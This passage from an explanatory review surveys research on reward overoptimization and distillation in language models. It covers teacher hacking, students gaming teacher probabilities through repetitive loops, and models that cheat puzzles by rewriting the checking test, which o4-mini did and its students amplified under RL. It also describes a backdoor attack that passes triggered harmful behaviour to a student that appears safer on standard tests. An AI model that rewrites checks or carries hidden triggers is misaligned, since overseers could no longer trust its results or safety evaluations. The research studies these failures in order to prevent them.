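where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4. By a divergence of about 55, the student is no better than when it started.

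DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained with DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

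More preference data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much a student can gain from $M$ comparisons with a KL budget of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma_r \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The second term comes from counting the relevant answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the comparisons provide no information about any other answer. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations above the average.

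With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the limit is 4.2 standard deviations, and a hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to 5.2. The formula also suggests how far to let the student move, since in this example a divergence above about 8.7 can't raise the limit and only gives the student more room for reward hacking.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. A curve of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gains. But the experiments defined the large model's preferences as correct. If labellers are wrong about what is good, a model trained on more of their comparisons will only reproduce their mistake more accurately.

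### Hacking a teacher

A student can also exploit a teacher that supplies token probabilities. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training that brings a student closer to its teacher but further from the truth the teacher was meant to represent.

One experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both learned from a limited set of that model's summaries. The student then trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of the teacher's summaries, with the teacher's token probabilities as targets. It kept moving closer to the teacher but eventually began to move away from the largest model. The student also matched the teacher better on prompts it had never seen, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting.

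Generating new summaries for every pass eliminated the hacking, whether the teacher or the student wrote them, so variety in the data mattered more than who wrote it. More varied prompts also helped.

Tiapkin and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which the student starts closer to the truth than the teacher. Every step towards the teacher can then take the student further from the truth. They consider this case unrealistic because teachers are usually larger and better than their students, but it describes a critic that is weaker than its student.

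Fresh text does not always prevent teacher hacking. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text that the teacher's predictions depend on, so it can learn to write text that makes those predictions easy to match. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mismatch Matters* that students did this by repeating themselves, and one wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share of answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards.

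If a text has repeated a sentence ten times, the same sentence is a very good guess for what comes next, however bad the text is. Yu and colleagues took loops from the student's answers and varied the number of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued from the student's loops, it kept repeating them in 93% of cases. In one loop, the median divergence was 0.0004 per token. A thousand tokens at that level would add only 0.4 to the total, less than a single token that the teacher strongly disfavours would add.

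Agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to what the student still has to learn. Training only on the 60% of positions where the student and teacher agreed most gave an accuracy of 7.2%, compared with 6.9% for ordinary on-policy distillation and 14.6% for training on the 20% where they disagreed most.

Yu and colleagues' own method uses only the positions with the largest disagreements. The most negative 1% of tokens had contributed nearly half of the total gradient, so the method replaces the log-ratio $a$ with $2(e^{a/2} - 1)$, which can't fall below −2. It also directly raises the probability of tokens that the teacher favours and the student rarely samples. Accuracy rose to 20.2%, and the average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

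### A good writer but a poor judge

A critic that can produce good work can't always recognise it. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this with one teacher in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They treat the teacher's token probabilities as a reward for whatever the student writes. The table shows the results when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter base model to solve competition mathematics problems.

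| Model | Correct answers | Cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher almost never wrote long, repetitive answers, but it gave them high rewards when the student wrote them. This was already visible in the untrained student's answers. When Cui and colleagues ranked them by the teacher's average reward per token, the top answers were longer and more repetitive than the rest, and almost always wrong. With another teacher-student pair, the top answers were shorter and more often correct, and training worked well.

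The teacher's reward measures how predictable each token is given the preceding text, rather than grading the answer's quality. The same teacher might well reject a looping answer if prompted to grade the whole answer, although this experiment didn't test that.

Two changes reduced the problem without replacing the teacher. Ignoring answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though it left only about 10% of the answers in use. Starting from a student already trained with SFT raised it to 16.4%, because this student rarely wrote the kind of answer the teacher overrated.

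### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Some of a teacher's mistakes are more harmful than others. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher that usually acts correctly but takes a random action on a fraction $\eta$ of steps. They ask what is required to learn the teacher's noise-free policy.

If the teacher has a 5% chance of acting randomly at each step ($\eta = 0.05$), it completes 100 steps without a random action only 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100}$). After a random action, the rest of the trajectory shows how to act in a situation that a correct teacher might never have reached. Sriraman and colleagues prove that a student learning only from such trajectories can need exponentially more examples as the task gets longer. If the student acts and the teacher only labels each situation, the number of examples grows much more slowly, as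 a power of the task's length. A wrong label then doesn't affect which situation comes next, and the student can still identify the correct action from many labels.

The result by Foster and colleagues that cloning can match interactive learning assumed a teacher worth copying exactly. In other experiments, on adding 31 numbers and on school mathematics, cloning and learning on the student's own text did about equally well with a clean teacher, but learning on the student's own text did much better with a noisy one. The main proofs for noisy teachers assume that the developer knows how the noise behaves. A version for unknown noise requires the noise-free policy to always take the same action in the same situation.

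Systematic mistakes don't average out. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle as two program files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test so that it always passed.

The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers followed common practice and kept every attempt that passed the test. This left 15,599 examples, about 1.2% of which were cheats. The student models imitated these examples and then trained with GRPO, using the same test as the reward.

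Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during RL. When the imitation stage came first, most of the other six cheated at least some of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 hardly cheated.

The students almost never cheated straight after imitation, so testing them then would have revealed very little. But RL can reinforce even rare cheating. A student that cheats in 0.1% of 100,000 attempts will be rewarded for it about 100 times. The correction stage introduced an action that the students might not have found by themselves, and the scoring stage then made it common.

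Imitation also influenced how the students cheated. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through RL alone always changed the target number to one it could reach. The 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated o4-mini rewrote the test instead. The students' cheating also spread from the puzzle to ordinary programming problems.

The share of cheats seems to have mattered more than their number. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, 100 of them cheats, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended up cheating about 80% of the time. The same model had stayed below 20% with nearly twice as many cheats among 15,599 examples. Khalifa and colleagues' filter could not have caught any of them, because it used the same test that the cheats were designed to pass. Checking the solution itself would have found them easily.

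An attacker can also use a teacher to pass on harmful behaviour. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the teacher behaves harmfully only when a prompt contains a trigger. When the training prompts included the trigger, a student that started without this behaviour learned it. The student also became better at refusing ordinary harmful requests, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

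### Lessons from problems the teacher can't solve

A teacher that gets a problem wrong can still give useful feedback on it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, ran on-policy distillation on 7,000 mathematics problems that two teachers had both solved and, separately, on 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows the change in each student's average accuracy on six tests, in percentage points.

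| Student | Teacher | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | Same size, with extra RL | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters, no extra RL | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters, with extra RL | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters, no extra RL | +1.2 | +0.2 |

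The choice of teacher greatly affected the results, but whether the teacher could solve the problems made little difference. Each teacher had only one attempt at each problem, so it might have solved some of the "failed" ones on another try. But in on-policy distillation, the teacher only compares possible next tokens in the student's text, so it can favor a sensible step without being able to finish the solution.

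The researchers argue that a good teacher shows the student where in a solution many next tokens are reasonable and where only one is. They measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. In successful runs, the student's pattern of high and low entropy came to resemble the teacher's. The researchers then gave one teacher another teacher's entropy pattern without changing which tokens it preferred. When the pattern came from a successful teacher, this change was enough to improve the student.

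An imperfect teacher gives better feedback on some answers than on others. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, first trained a student on problems its teacher had solved. They then checked which of the student's earlier answers to the other problems had become more likely, and gave those answers more weight in the final training. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 69.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 66.4% when all answers were weighted equally.

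### Skills but not facts

A student seems to learn mostly procedure from its teacher. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated procedure from knowledge with made-up arithmetic. Each fact was a random table that turned two digits into a third, so a model could only memorise it. The student knew 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. One teacher knew five more tables. Another knew no extra tables but could do branching calculations, which involve working out separate parts and then combining them.

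Averaged over four models, students of the second teacher solved 79.1% of branching calculations with structures they hadn't seen in training. With a teacher that had nothing to add, students solved 0.7%. Students of the first teacher answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables and 0.5% of chains that used them.

The cause was that reverse KL pushes the student only weakly towards tokens it rarely produces, and a student that doesn't know a fact rarely produces the right answer. Forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. It worked about equally well on the teacher's text and the student's. But training on the student's own text helped with branching calculations, where the student had to work from its own intermediate results.

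The same difference appeared with real questions. A teacher that had memorised the answers to 809 questions about events in 2026 scored 84.6% on them, but its student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% raised its student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%.

Another result from Cui and colleagues is harder to reconcile with these gains. In their successful runs, training made correct answers much more frequent, but the trained students solved no problems beyond the 73 that the original student could solve with enough attempts. They solved only 65 and 63 of those.

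The teachers may explain the difference. Cui and colleagues made their successful teachers by applying RL to the same model as the student, so those teachers may have been more reliable without having a different range of skills. Tang and Yang gave their teacher a skill that the student almost completely lacked, but the student already knew every table and could carry out each step, so it only had to learn what to do next. That made the right token much easier to reach than an unknown digit. This explanation is also consistent with the success on problems the teachers had failed, since a failed solution can follow a sound procedure most of the way.

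None of these experiments tested values. By analogy, a rule against blaming suppliers in writing might transfer like a skill, because the student can already write neutral sentences. The student would probably not learn facts this way, such as the name of the one supplier who prefers a phone call.

### Training with no teacher

Some of the improvement may not come from the teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) checked whether teachers raised the probability of correct final answers and lowered that of wrong ones. A 4-billion-parameter teacher lowered the probability of 20.4% of the correct answers and raised that of 40.8% of the wrong ones. A 235-billion-parameter teacher lowered the probability of 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the wrong ones, apparently because the small student's writing was so unlike its own.

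The student improved anyway. It did about as well when it trained only on answers the teacher had misjudged in this way. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave a fixed penalty of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had given the lowest probability when it wrote them. This worked as well as ordinary on-policy distillation. A fixed reward of +0.2 on the same tokens made the student produce nonsense.

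The penalty may work because a long solution gives a model thousands of chances to pick a bad, improbable token. If the chance is 0.1% per token, a 5,000-token answer avoids all such tokens less than 1% of the time. If training cuts the chance to 0.01%, the answer avoids them all 61% of the time. Larger penalties at points of high entropy worked better still, raising accuracy on the 2024 AIME to 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

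A fixed penalty contains no information about what anyone wants. If a student improves just as much without its critic, the improvement can't show that the student learned the critic's values, or anything else, from it. Tang and Yang used a control teacher to rule out this possibility for branching calculations, but many studies of distillation have no such control. Ding and Zhang's penalty also depends on the student's usual behaviour being good. For example, it would make a student that confidently writes accusing emails write them more consistently.

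Self-distillation still needs outside help, which in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) is a reference answer or a worked solution. Someone has to supply it, so the method still relies on a critic, but at an earlier stage.

### Going beyond the teacher

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang and colleagues try to train students to outperform their teachers. They use reward extrapolation, which exaggerates the teacher's changes by setting the reward factor $\lambda$ above 1.

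In one test, the teacher was a copy of the student that had gone through RL on mathematics. The teacher scored 46.0% on four competitions. Ordinary distillation brought the student to 46.5%, and extrapolation with $\lambda = 1.25$ brought it to 48.0%. Another 100 steps of RL raised the teacher only to 46.9%, so the student's lead wasn't just due to the teacher's training having stopped too early. But $\lambda = 1.5$ made training unstable and lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student hacking the reward implied by the teacher's probabilities, because a few tokens can have very large log-ratios for reasons unrelated to quality.

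Students trained with extrapolation didn't outperform a much larger teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7%, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 45.3% with extrapolation and 42.6% with ordinary distillation. In Ai and colleagues' comparison, which used an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, extrapolation did worse than ordinary distillation, scoring 61.0% instead of 65.4% on the 2024 AIME and 29.0% instead of 44.2% on a set of programming problems.

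The reference model may account for some of this. When the teacher is a copy of the student retrained with RL, the two differ only by what RL added, but a larger teacher also differs from the student in knowledge and capacity. Yang and colleagues got better results by using the larger teacher's pre-RL version as the reference, but developers often don't have access to that version.

*RISE* (2026) avoids outside teachers because their predictions become unreliable as the student's reasoning grows less familiar to them. It instead builds a teacher by extrapolating from the student's own path through training. The student can then keep improving without a better model to copy, but the direction of its changes still depends on the feedback it has already received. If that feedback had rewarded the student for rewriting a test so that it always passes, extrapolation would push the student further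 towards rewriting tests.
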